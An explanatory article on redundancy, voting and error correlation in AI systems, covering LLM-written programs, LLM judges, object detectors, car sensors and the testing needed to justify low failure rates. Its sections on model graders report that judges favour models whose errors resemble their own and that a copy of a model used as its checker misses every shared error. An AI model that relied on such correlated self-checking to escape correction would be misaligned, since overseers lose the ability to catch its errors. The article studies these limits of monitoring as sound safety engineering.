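According to the paper's abstract, many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and according to its introduction, weaknesses in the specification caused most errors. But its own analysis of the faults points mainly to a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1),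 the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If the permitted radius is 8, a program with this fault wrongly finds that the points don't fit.

The specification is hard here but not ambiguous, because it does not ask for the circle through the points. Knight and Leveson likewise judged that none of the shared faults in their 1986 experiment came from ambiguity. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, which compare angles. A programmer can measure the angle on either side of the corner, and the two methods agree in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding. This ambiguity affected far fewer programs than the circle condition did.

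Rewriting an ambiguous sentence helps every team, but a clear sentence that many people misread needs a worked example or a targeted test. A test with three points almost in a line could have exposed the circle mistake, and correcting that mistake would have removed nearly all the failures that remained after the vote.

### How much of the ideal gain voting achieves

The repetition used a single specification, while Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. They counted a program as reliable only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

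To measure the benefit of voting, they defined redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average reliability alone)

A value of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it brought no improvement. On average, a single program was reliable in 88 per cent of cases, a vote among three in 90 per cent and a vote among five in 91 per cent. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. These figures imply that a vote among five independent programs would have been reliable in about 95 per cent of cases.

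| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference, and changing the prompt made very little. One prompt asked for unconventional solutions, a low-effort way to try to force diversity, but it did not make failures noticeably more different. The most effective pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs.

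Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was reliable in 98 per cent of cases, and the most reliable mixed pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, in 97 per cent. Voting looks good compared with the average because weaker programs lower that average, but a designer can choose the best model. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the strongest model alone before paying for several.

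Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. The study's estimate for independent failures assumes that all tests within each of these groups are equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, the estimate is wrong if difficulty varies within a group, so part of the measured overlap may reflect some tests being harder than others. The programs fail together either way, so the cause makes no difference to the voter.

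Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same flaw. The task depended on where values lay in a grid, but those programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. Knight and Leveson had instead found different faults that caused failures on the same inputs. Voting can mask a shared flaw as long as the programs fail on different inputs, but this protection may disappear if the mix of inputs changes in use.

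The study left out the largest models, and several of those it tested were already old in 2026. It also excluded problems that nearly all the programs solved or nearly all failed, so its reliability figures do not apply to other work. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, partly because they avoided simple errors common among weaker ones. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on edge cases. If a designer replaces a weak model with a strong one and asks it for three versions of a program, the versions will probably be better but still not independent.

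## Diversity among learned models and among sensors

Programs written by the same strong language model tend to fail on the same inputs, and so do networks trained on the same images. Engineers can read the programs' code to look for the shared mistake, but they can't find a network's mistakes by reading its millions of parameters. The designer therefore has to build in differences between the networks beforehand, then measure how often they still fail on the same inputs.

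### Eight ways to make components differ

TR 5469 lists eight kinds of diversity, but not the shared causes that each one removes. Engineers can work out most of these causes by asking what two components would still have in common.

| Difference between components | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | One team's habits and slips | Public data, pretrained networks and methods that all teams use |
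| Labelling rules | A rule that mislabels some cases, such as people pushing bicycles | Images in which no labeller can see the object |
| Problem formulation | Errors tied to one question, such as which class an object belongs to | A poor image, or gaps in shared data |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one data set | Conditions that neither data set contains |
| Hardware | A faulty chip design | Everything the network learned |
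| Sensing | Conditions that defeat one type of sensor | Objects hidden from every sensor |
| Self-checks | Blind spots of one checking method | Confident errors that both methods accept |
| AI technique | Weaknesses of one type of model | Shared data and labels |

Running networks on different hardware protects least against wrong outputs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 says that deep networks are not very vulnerable to random bit errors. For vehicles, giving a second network a different problem to solve looks more promising. An overturned lorry may match none of the classes that one network has learned, but a second network that only estimates how far the road ahead is clear doesn't need to classify it.

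Changing the AI technique may achieve less than designers hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models that grade answers with a cheaper kind of grader called a decision model. On 82 of the 83 questions that the decision model got confidently wrong, the median of three language models was the same wrong answer. For some of those 83 questions, the graders may have been right and the human label wrong.

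TR 5469 optimistically states that independent training should make networks "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can reveal such failures, but it can rule them out only for the conditions simulated.

### Measuring shared failures

Suppose two networks each sort the same 100 images into four classes and get 10 wrong. They are both wrong on 6 images, and on 4 of those they choose the same wrong class.

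| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| At least one is right (coverage) | 94 of 100 | 94% |
| Both are right (certainty) | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| Exactly one is right (disagreement) | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Error correlation | (0.06 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) | 0.56 |

If the networks failed independently, both would be wrong on only one image. If they chose among the three wrong classes at random, they would give the same wrong answer on a third of the images they both misclassified. The terms coverage and certainty come from Fumio Machida's work on image classification. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) extended that work to images with many objects.

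The measure to use depends on what the system does when the networks disagree. If it can stop safely, only the 4 images that both networks put in the same wrong class are dangerous. If it has to carry on, even a perfect way of choosing between the two answers fails on the 6 images that both networks get wrong.

Disagreement alone is a poor guide for choosing models, because inaccurate models often disagree. Two networks that each fail on a random 40 per cent of images disagree on 48 per cent of them, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. For any pair, the average error rate equals the share on which both fail plus half the share on which they disagree, in this case 16 + 24 = 40 per cent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) used this identity in an audit of 30 language models. One measure of diversity ranked groups of three models almost exactly as their average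 error rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so a designer who picked the most "diverse" group would mostly have picked the least accurate one.

To adjust for accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

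The two networks in the example give the same answer on 90 images: the 86 that both get right and the 4 that both put in the same wrong class. Independent networks would agree on about 81, so κ is 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise measures are not enough when a system has three or more components. Suppose three networks each get 10 of 100 images wrong, and every pair fails together on 2. If all three share the same 2 images, a majority vote fails on 2. If each pair fails together on a different 2 images, the three never all fail at once, but the vote fails on 6. A designer should therefore count failures under the rule the system will use to combine outputs.

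### Object detection with several models or cameras

Machida and others who study multi-version image classification have mainly introduced diversity by using either several models, as in Doran and Reif's digit experiment, or several versions of the input image.

Nagao and Machida tested both sources of diversity on object detection. In a driving simulator, they mounted five cameras on a car and recorded 2,000 images from each. One system ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on up to five camera views, and the other ran up to five detectors on the centre camera's view. They scored the systems by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

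| Components | Coverage, more cameras | Majority score, more cameras | Coverage, more models | Majority score, more models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.522 | 0.81 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.436 | 0.90 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.402 | 0.93 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.394 | 0.95 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.374 | 0.96 | 0.559 |

Using different models covered more errors than using different views, and only the different models improved the voted score. The table may understate the value of the extra cameras, because the experiment took its correct answers from the centre view and accepted a detection only if the area shared by its box and the correct box was at least half of the total area they covered. From a camera 30 centimetres to the side, a pedestrian half a metre wide appears displaced by 60 per cent of her width, so even a perfect box around her overlaps the centre-view box by only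 25 per cent on this measure. A real vehicle would convert the views to common coordinates before comparing them.

The four-model vote scored 0.021 higher than the best single detector, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588. The rule kept any object that at least half the models reported, so it required two votes out of four but three out of five. Some of the rise and fall in score between three and five models therefore probably reflects the voting threshold, though the fifth model was also the weakest.

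Nagao and Machida then tried all 21 pairs and 35 trios from a pool of seven detectors. Architecture had the most effect on coverage. Two YOLO detectors had a coverage of about 0.85, while FCOS and SSD, whose architectures differ, reached 0.93. But high coverage did not guarantee a good result. A system that kept every object that either FCOS or SSD reported scored 0.551, while FCOS alone scored 0.570. Under a majority vote, none of the 35 trios beat RetinaNet alone.

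Coverage only means that at least one component has the right answer, and a majority vote may still discard that answer. Coverage is more informative for systems in which it is acceptable to react to any single detection.

### Shared errors among language models

Developers now use language models to vote on answers and to check or grade each other's work. These methods work best if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

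Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. Different company names are weak evidence that two models make different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

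The questions cause some of this agreement. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from finance exams, notes that examiners base wrong options on plausible mistakes, which can lead different models to choose the same one. By contrast, wrong answers to the visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (2026) were spread roughly evenly across the wrong options.

Chen studied a more serious kind of overlap, in which every available model fails on the same question. All 67 models tested, from 21 developers, failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 per cent. Neither voting nor a router, a program that chooses which model should answer, can help when every model fails. However, 17 cases is a small number, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

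Chen found almost no multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer the same questions in their own words, they all failed on 12.7 per cent of them. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 67 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, though a user could not tell which. It is therefore only weak evidence that models complement each other if they rarely all fail the same question on a multiple-choice test.

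Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With an average error correlation ρ between n judges, the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these nine judges ρ was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges would never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, so even a unanimous vote was not close to certain.

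The formula measures how much information a panel carries about average error rates and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. Direct tests of voting are also discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. In the audit of 30 models, voting beat the best member in about 10 per cent of all possible groups of three. That comparison assumes the designer already knows which member is best. When half the questions were used to choose the best member and the other half to test it, the share rose to 19 per cent.

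### Whether more capable models err more alike

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used κ to measure how similar the mistakes of models from different developers were within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for company, architecture and size.

Newer models make correlated errors on some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs of responses from the RewardBench test, each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models that were right about 66 per cent of the time. On a second data set, about safety, the three strong judges averaged 71 per cent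 accuracy, but a vote among them reached only 68 per cent. Voting makes results worse where most voters are wrong, as with the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

Wrong reference labels can produce much of this correlation, and they matter more for accurate models. Suppose each item has two possible answers, two judges err independently on 4 per cent of items each, and 4 per cent of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to err on nearly 8 per cent of the items, and both appear to err together on almost 4 per cent, which gives an error correlation of 0.46 even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had only a slight effect on their small open-weight judges, but those judges make so many real errors that a few wrong labels hardly matter. Any two of the strong judges failed together on only about 20 of the 400 pairs, few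 enough for a person to recheck.

By contrast, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch and found the most similar failures among the weaker models. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. However, the study measured similarity by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed. This ratio rises with the failure rate even when the failures are unrelated. For example, it would be about 43 per cent for two models that each fail at random on 60 per cent of questions, but only about 5 per cent if each failed on 10 per cent.

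In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of the two best models over 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 within a weaker group. One pair of models cannot outweigh a trend across 130, but it does show that strong models can have different weaknesses. A designer who needs two models should therefore measure the correlation between the particular pair.

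Measuring how often models fail together normally takes labelled questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of shared failure that needs no labels. They compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, so the saving indicates how alike the models write. On other tests, the fifth of model pairs with the least similar writing shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the fifth with the most similar writing. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not show this difference. The relation was fairly weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

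### A model checked by a copy of itself

Suppose the first network from the earlier example classifies 100 images, and a checker accepts each answer only if it reaches the same one. If the checker is an identical copy, it accepts all 100 answers, including the 10 wrong ones. If it is the second network, it rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and accepts the other 4, but it also rejects 4 correct answers. The copy may look like the better checker to someone who counts only false alarms, because it produces none.

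Two runs of one language model can give different answers and still make similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of agents running the same small model estimated unknown quantities. The median correlation across models between two teammates' errors on the same question was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the set of questions. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of answers removes at most a tenth of the error variance. Retraining a model from a different random starting point helps somewhat more. Hossain and colleagues report error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in this way, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

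Using a model to check a close relative is also risky, because a judge that makes the same error as the model it grades will mark that error as correct. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers and marked 71 per cent of those from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

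A checker from a different model family is not necessarily better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The second stage of checking helped most where its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced, though the comparison covered only six set-ups. A check that doesn't rely on a model to decide what is true, such as running a program or looking up a statute, avoids this problem.

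Diversity can still help when designers select for it. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a team of models chosen to complement each other had an accuracy of 0.711, compared with 0.664 for the best single model. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that choosing models for both difference and quality worked better than choosing for quality alone. Chen found that a varied team outperformed repeated samples from one model when quality was equal, but equal quality is hard to achieve in practice. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges to six strong ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but a vote among all 11 was right only 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok together.

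### What cameras, radar and lidar miss

A second model cannot recover what the sensor never recorded, so driverless vehicles often combine different types of sensor. Cameras record light from the surroundings. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser pulses, and both measure the reflections.

| Sensor | Measures well | Often misses or misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, signs, traffic lights, fine detail | Objects in darkness, glare or fog; distance |
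| Radar | Distance and speed, even in fog and darkness | Fine shape; stationary objects near signs or bridges |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, even in darkness | Colour; objects in thick fog or spray; very dark surfaces |

A network using a single camera must infer distance from clues such as size. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres, so if the network mistakes the child for an adult, it overestimates the distance by half. Radar measures distance directly but direction imprecisely. With a beam two degrees wide, it cannot separate objects less than about 3.5 metres apart at a distance of 100 metres, and it may not distinguish a car stopped under a bridge from the bridge itself. Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at that distance.

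Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, because both depend on light. Radar therefore complements a camera better than lidar does in fog. On a clear road at night, lidar is a good second source. No combination of these sensors on the vehicle can detect a child standing behind a parked van.

Different sensors can also miss the same object for different reasons. In May 2016 a Tesla with both a camera and a radar drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla said the system had not detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar filters out objects that look like overhead road signs, to avoid unnecessary braking.

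### Separate channels and fused ones

Engineers can feed all the sensor data into one fused network, or build a separate channel to interpret each sensor's data. A fused network can combine weak evidence, such as a faint shape in the camera image and a faint radar echo that may together reveal a pedestrian whom neither sensor would reveal alone. But it is a single learned component, and it can misread good data from all its sensors, much as the Uber test car's software did. It may also come to depend on whichever sensor was most useful in training, so engineers need to test it with each sensor switched off in turn.

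Keeping channels separate reduces accuracy somewhat but makes their failures more nearly independent. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, has proposed a camera channel and a channel of radar and lidar, each able to support driving on its own. The beta factor limits the benefit here too. If 1 per cent of each channel's misses are shared, using both channels reduces misses by a factor of at most about 100 compared with using one.

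A vehicle can also use both arrangements, with a fused network for the driving and a separate radar channel for the emergency brake.

### Cameras alone or several types of sensor

Tesla stopped fitting radar to its Model 3 and Model Y in North America in 2021, and its cars now drive with about eight cameras and no lidar. Leaving out lidar saves much less money than it once did, although each sensor still needs wiring, cleaning and calibration. Early roof-mounted lidars cost about $75,000, while the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a unit for under $200 in 2025. Simplicity is a better argument for using only cameras, because engineers have one kind of data to collect and label, and fewer parts can go out of alignment.

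Musk also argues that conflicting readings make a car less safe, because it has to choose which sensor to rely on. In August 2025 he said this was why cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, could not drive on highways, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public three months later. Sensors do conflict, and a car that brakes for every radar echo will stop for bridges. But removing a sensor only hides the conflict, and does not correct the camera when the camera is wrong. Removing radar also did not clearly end false braking in Teslas. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. Some cars from those model years were built without radar.

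People drive with their eyes, as defenders of cameras point out, and they slow down in fog. A camera-only car can do the same. If its cameras can see 30 metres, its brakes act after half a second and it slows at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from about 58 kilometres per hour. But the car has to recognise how far it can see, which is hard because cameras record fog and an empty road in much the same way. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the company's driver assistance system in use.

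Waymo takes the opposite approach. The sixth generation of its system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. The previous generation had 29 cameras, so a system can combine several types of sensor without needing more sensors in total. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, adds thermal cameras, which detect body heat in the dark. Among carmakers, Xpeng dropped lidar from some models in 2024 but kept radar, while Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar.

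More sensors have not prevented safety recalls at Waymo. In 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and later recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses. A school bus is easy to detect, so the second problem was probably in how the software decided to act.

### Why fleet comparisons do not isolate the sensors

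Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The study compares a complete driving system with people, so the lidar's contribution cannot be separated out. Tesla publishes the number of miles between crashes for cars in which a human driver supervises the system and can take over, so its figures depend on the driver as well as the cameras.

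The two fleets also differ in their maps, software, speeds, weather and roads, and any of these differences can make the safer fleet appear more dangerous. Suppose human drivers crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 3 times in cities. A fleet that is as safe as human drivers and drives 90 per cent of its miles on highways crashes 0.75 times per million miles. A fleet that is a third safer than human drivers but drives only in cities crashes 2 times per million miles, almost three times the first fleet's rate.

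NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but the reports do not include the miles driven, so comparing the number of reports favours small fleets. The reporting rules also differ between supervised and driverless systems, which accurate mileage would not correct.

A fairer comparison changes only the sensors. Engineers can record drives with cameras, radar and lidar, train one perception system on all of the data and another on the camera images alone, and count the obstacles each misses on the same roads. They should give both systems the same amount of training and tuning, and design the second for cameras from the start, because a network built for lidar and then run without it will do worse than one designed for cameras. Recordings cannot show how the rest of the drive would have gone if the car had braked earlier, so the engineers also need simulation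 or a closed track to find out which misses would have ended in a collision.

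## Testing the measures and judging the evidence

Replaying recorded drives can show which of two sets of sensors misses more obstacles, but an assessor who has to accept or reject a design needs evidence about the whole system. The assessor may work for the manufacturer, a certification company or a regulator. The best evidence for an output limit comes from sending it the worst possible commands and breaking its parts on purpose. Judging redundancy takes far more tests, because the assessor needs to know how often the redundant channels fail together.

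### Testing a limit

Engineers test a limit by disconnecting the AI component and sending commands from a test computer. For the packing-station gripper, they command 1,000 newtons, let the jaws close on a force gauge and read the peak. They should do this in the conditions that make the motor strongest. Copper conducts better when cold, so a motor on a fixed supply voltage is stronger before its windings warm up. If the windings warm by 60 degrees over an hour's work, a gripper that squeezes with 100 newtons at the end of that hour can squeeze with about 124 newtons at the start. A supply voltage 10 per cent too high adds another 10 per cent to the force.

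The most dangerous input is often a sequence of commands rather than a single one. Testers of an insulin pump, for example, should request the largest dose every five minutes, starting ten minutes before the hour, to find out whether the hourly count restarts on the hour. Random commands rarely produce such sequences. If each command can raise or lower a robot's speed by 0.1 metres per second, 50 random commands typically change it by about 0.7 metres per second, while 50 commands to accelerate raise it by 5 metres per second.

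Random commands are better at finding mistakes that nobody thought of. For example, a network can output a value called "not a number" after an invalid calculation such as dividing zero by zero. Computers never treat this value as greater than 100, so code that replaces only commands above 100 newtons passes it to the motor. Testing the code with a command of 1,000 newtons would not reveal this flaw, but testing it with random 32-bit patterns would, because about one in 256 of them stands for "not a number" in the usual format.

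The next step is to put a dummy finger between the gripper's jaws and break the limiter and its sensors. The table lists some faults for a gripper that relies on a software limit.

| Injected fault | Reason to reject the design |
|---|---|
| Force sensor unplugged | The jaws keep closing |
| Force sensor frozen at a normal reading | The force passes 100 newtons |
| Limiter program halted while the jaws close | The motor keeps its current |
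| Commands from the network stop arriving | The jaws go on obeying the last one |
| Supply voltage dips briefly | The limit returns to a higher factory setting |

A frozen sensor is the hardest of these faults to handle because its reading looks plausible. A gripper with one sensor and a strong motor will probably fail this test, in which case the designer has to add a second sensor or fit a weaker motor.

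Testers should also cut the power at awkward moments, such as when the jaws are holding a heavy item or have closed on the dummy finger. When the power returns, the test computer should already be commanding full force, since a real network may restart before the limiter does. On an insulin pump, the dangerous moment for a power cut is between delivering a dose and recording it, because the pump may deliver the same dose again when it restarts. Recording each dose before delivery avoids this, although a power cut may then leave the patient with too little insulin.

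### Testing redundant channels

Disabling each channel in turn shows whether the others can do the job and whether the system detects the loss. A sensor can fail in more than one way, so switching it off doesn't test every failure. If each of the gripper's three hand sensors can be working, stuck on "hand" or stuck on "no hand", there are 27 combinations, few enough to try them all.

Faults shared by several channels need their own tests. Testers can smear every lens, lower the voltage of a common power supply, load the same wrong calibration into all channels, or freeze two of three sensors at the same value, as happened on the Lufthansa A321. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 also mentions changing individual weights in a network to imitate hardware faults. Doing this in one channel shows whether the voter catches a damaged network, but not whether two undamaged networks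 make the same mistake.

To find joint failures, testers can start with images that one network gets wrong, then vary the light, background and position of objects until the other networks fail too. Optimisation programs can automate the search. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research on image patterns that disrupt any classifier, so testers should expect to find some joint failures. Each one gives the designer something to fix, but the number found does not show how often joint failures will happen in service, because the testers looked for them deliberately.

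In service, the system can log every disagreement between its channels. A drop in disagreements can mean that the channels are failing together more often. Suppose two channels each fail on 1 per cent of grips. If their failures are independent, they disagree about 198 times in 10,000 grips and fail together about once. If half of each channel's failures are shared, they disagree only about 100 times but fail together about 50 times. Shared failures in which both channels give the same wrong answer don't appear in the log, so someone also has to check a random sample of the cases in which the channels agreed.

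Bloomfield and Rushby call measurements of this kind safety performance indicators, because they show whether a supporting claim in the safety argument still holds. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for them. If the argument assumes 198 disagreements per 10,000 grips, a steady count of 100 should prompt an investigation, and so should a count of 400.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

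If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, a clean record must have a probability of no more than 5 per cent at that rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or three and a half days at one trial every ten seconds. Showing a rate below one in 100 million takes 300 million such trials, or 95 years at the same pace.

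Testers can continue after one failure if they planned for that possibility and leave the system unchanged, but the total number of trials required rises to about 4.7/p, or 47,000 for a failure rate of one in 10,000. If they repair the fault, they have a new system and must restart the count. The assessor should ask to see every test run, including abandoned ones. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, so a team that makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of at least one failure-free run to report.

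The trials also have to resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby say a valid statistical test requires a random selection from an accurate picture of how people will use the system, equipment that reproduces the real surroundings, and a reliable way to tell success from failure. The system must also not change over time, for example by accumulating data in its memory. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) treats the measured failure rate as a stand-in for the true one, because nobody can fully describe the inputs that a complex system such as a driverless car will receive.

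Test reports often count each image as a trial. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, more than the 30,000 in the calculation, but they may show only a few dozen different situations. Burton notes that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" also has to state the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many images in a row the system may get wrong. Under such a requirement, each encounter with a pedestrian is one trial.

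A system with a low average error rate can still be dangerously unreliable in some conditions. The National Academies recommend measuring error rates separately in each scenario, such as night driving or heavy rain. If the design has 20 scenarios and each needs an error rate below one in 10,000, the number of trials needed rises to 600,000, or 30,000 per scenario.

By the same formula, if the gripper's weak motor passed 20 tests, that would show only that it exceeds its limit less than about once in seven grips. The tests are still convincing because engineers know why the motor cannot push harder. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how such knowledge adds to test results. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n hours. If engineers have examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults,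 they can expect about another 10n hours. This method suits a simple limiter, but nobody understands how a large neural network works well enough to justify that confidence.

### Multiplying the rates of two channels

A manufacturer might test two channels 30,000 times each, see no failures, and multiply one in 10,000 by one in 10,000 to claim a joint failure rate of one in 100 million. The correct formula is

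P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The tests of channel B measured how often it fails on ordinary inputs, but the formula requires B's failure rate on the inputs where channel A fails, which may be much harder. To show that B fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of those, the testers need 30,000 inputs where A fails, and B must get all of them right. If A fails once in 10,000 trials, collecting these inputs takes 30,000 × 10,000 = 300 million trials, the same number as before.

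A weaker claim needs fewer trials. If B is right on every one of a representative sample of 300 failures of A, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that B fails on no more than 1 per cent of A's failures. If A is known to fail in one trial in 10,000, they can be equally confident that both fail in at most one trial in a million. Collecting 300 failures of A takes about three million trials, which is feasible for some systems.

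Multiplying probabilities can be sound when the second channel is a guard without AI, simple enough that it may have no design faults. Inputs that defeat the network would not cause a guard without design faults to fail. If the network fails once in 10,000 demands and engineers can justify 99.9 per cent confidence that the guard has no design faults, the probability that a design fault in the guard lets a network failure through is at most about one in 10 million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept very strong claims for systems with guards of this kind. Engineers still have to add the probability of random hardware failures in the guard, and they have to justify the 99.9 per cent by examining the design, because counting tests cannot establish it.

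### Whether simulation can show independence

TR 5469 differs from Bloomfield and Rushby on how far an assessor can trust redundant networks. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 says that developers who rely on redundancy can argue analytically that there are no common-cause failures, and should "demonstrate through simulation the absence of common cause failures". Bloomfield and Rushby write that there is "no feasible way to validate failure independence", and no strong reason to believe in it.

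Simulation makes it practical to run enough trials. If a simulator takes 10 milliseconds per trial, 300 million trials take about 35 days on one processor and less than a day on 50. But the result holds only if the simulated situations match the real ones, including the rare situations in which both networks fail. TR 5469 names this match as a key assumption in its discussion of statistical evaluation.

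A human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi then dragged the person for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this situation. They also argue that difficult cases do not become rarer as testers consider more of them, so a longer list of simulated scenarios may leave almost as much risk uncovered.

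For the very low failure rates that redundancy is often supposed to deliver, Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument, though they accept in a footnote that testing can support modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that it is missing. Simulation suits both tasks. If testers find a joint failure in simulation and can reproduce it with real sensors, the claim of independence is wrong, but finding none supports modest confidence at most. A reasonable assessor would accept a joint failure rate measured in realistic conditions, reject one calculated by multiplying the separate failure rates, and ask for an output limit or a guard without AI if the measured rate is too high.

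### Checking again after a change

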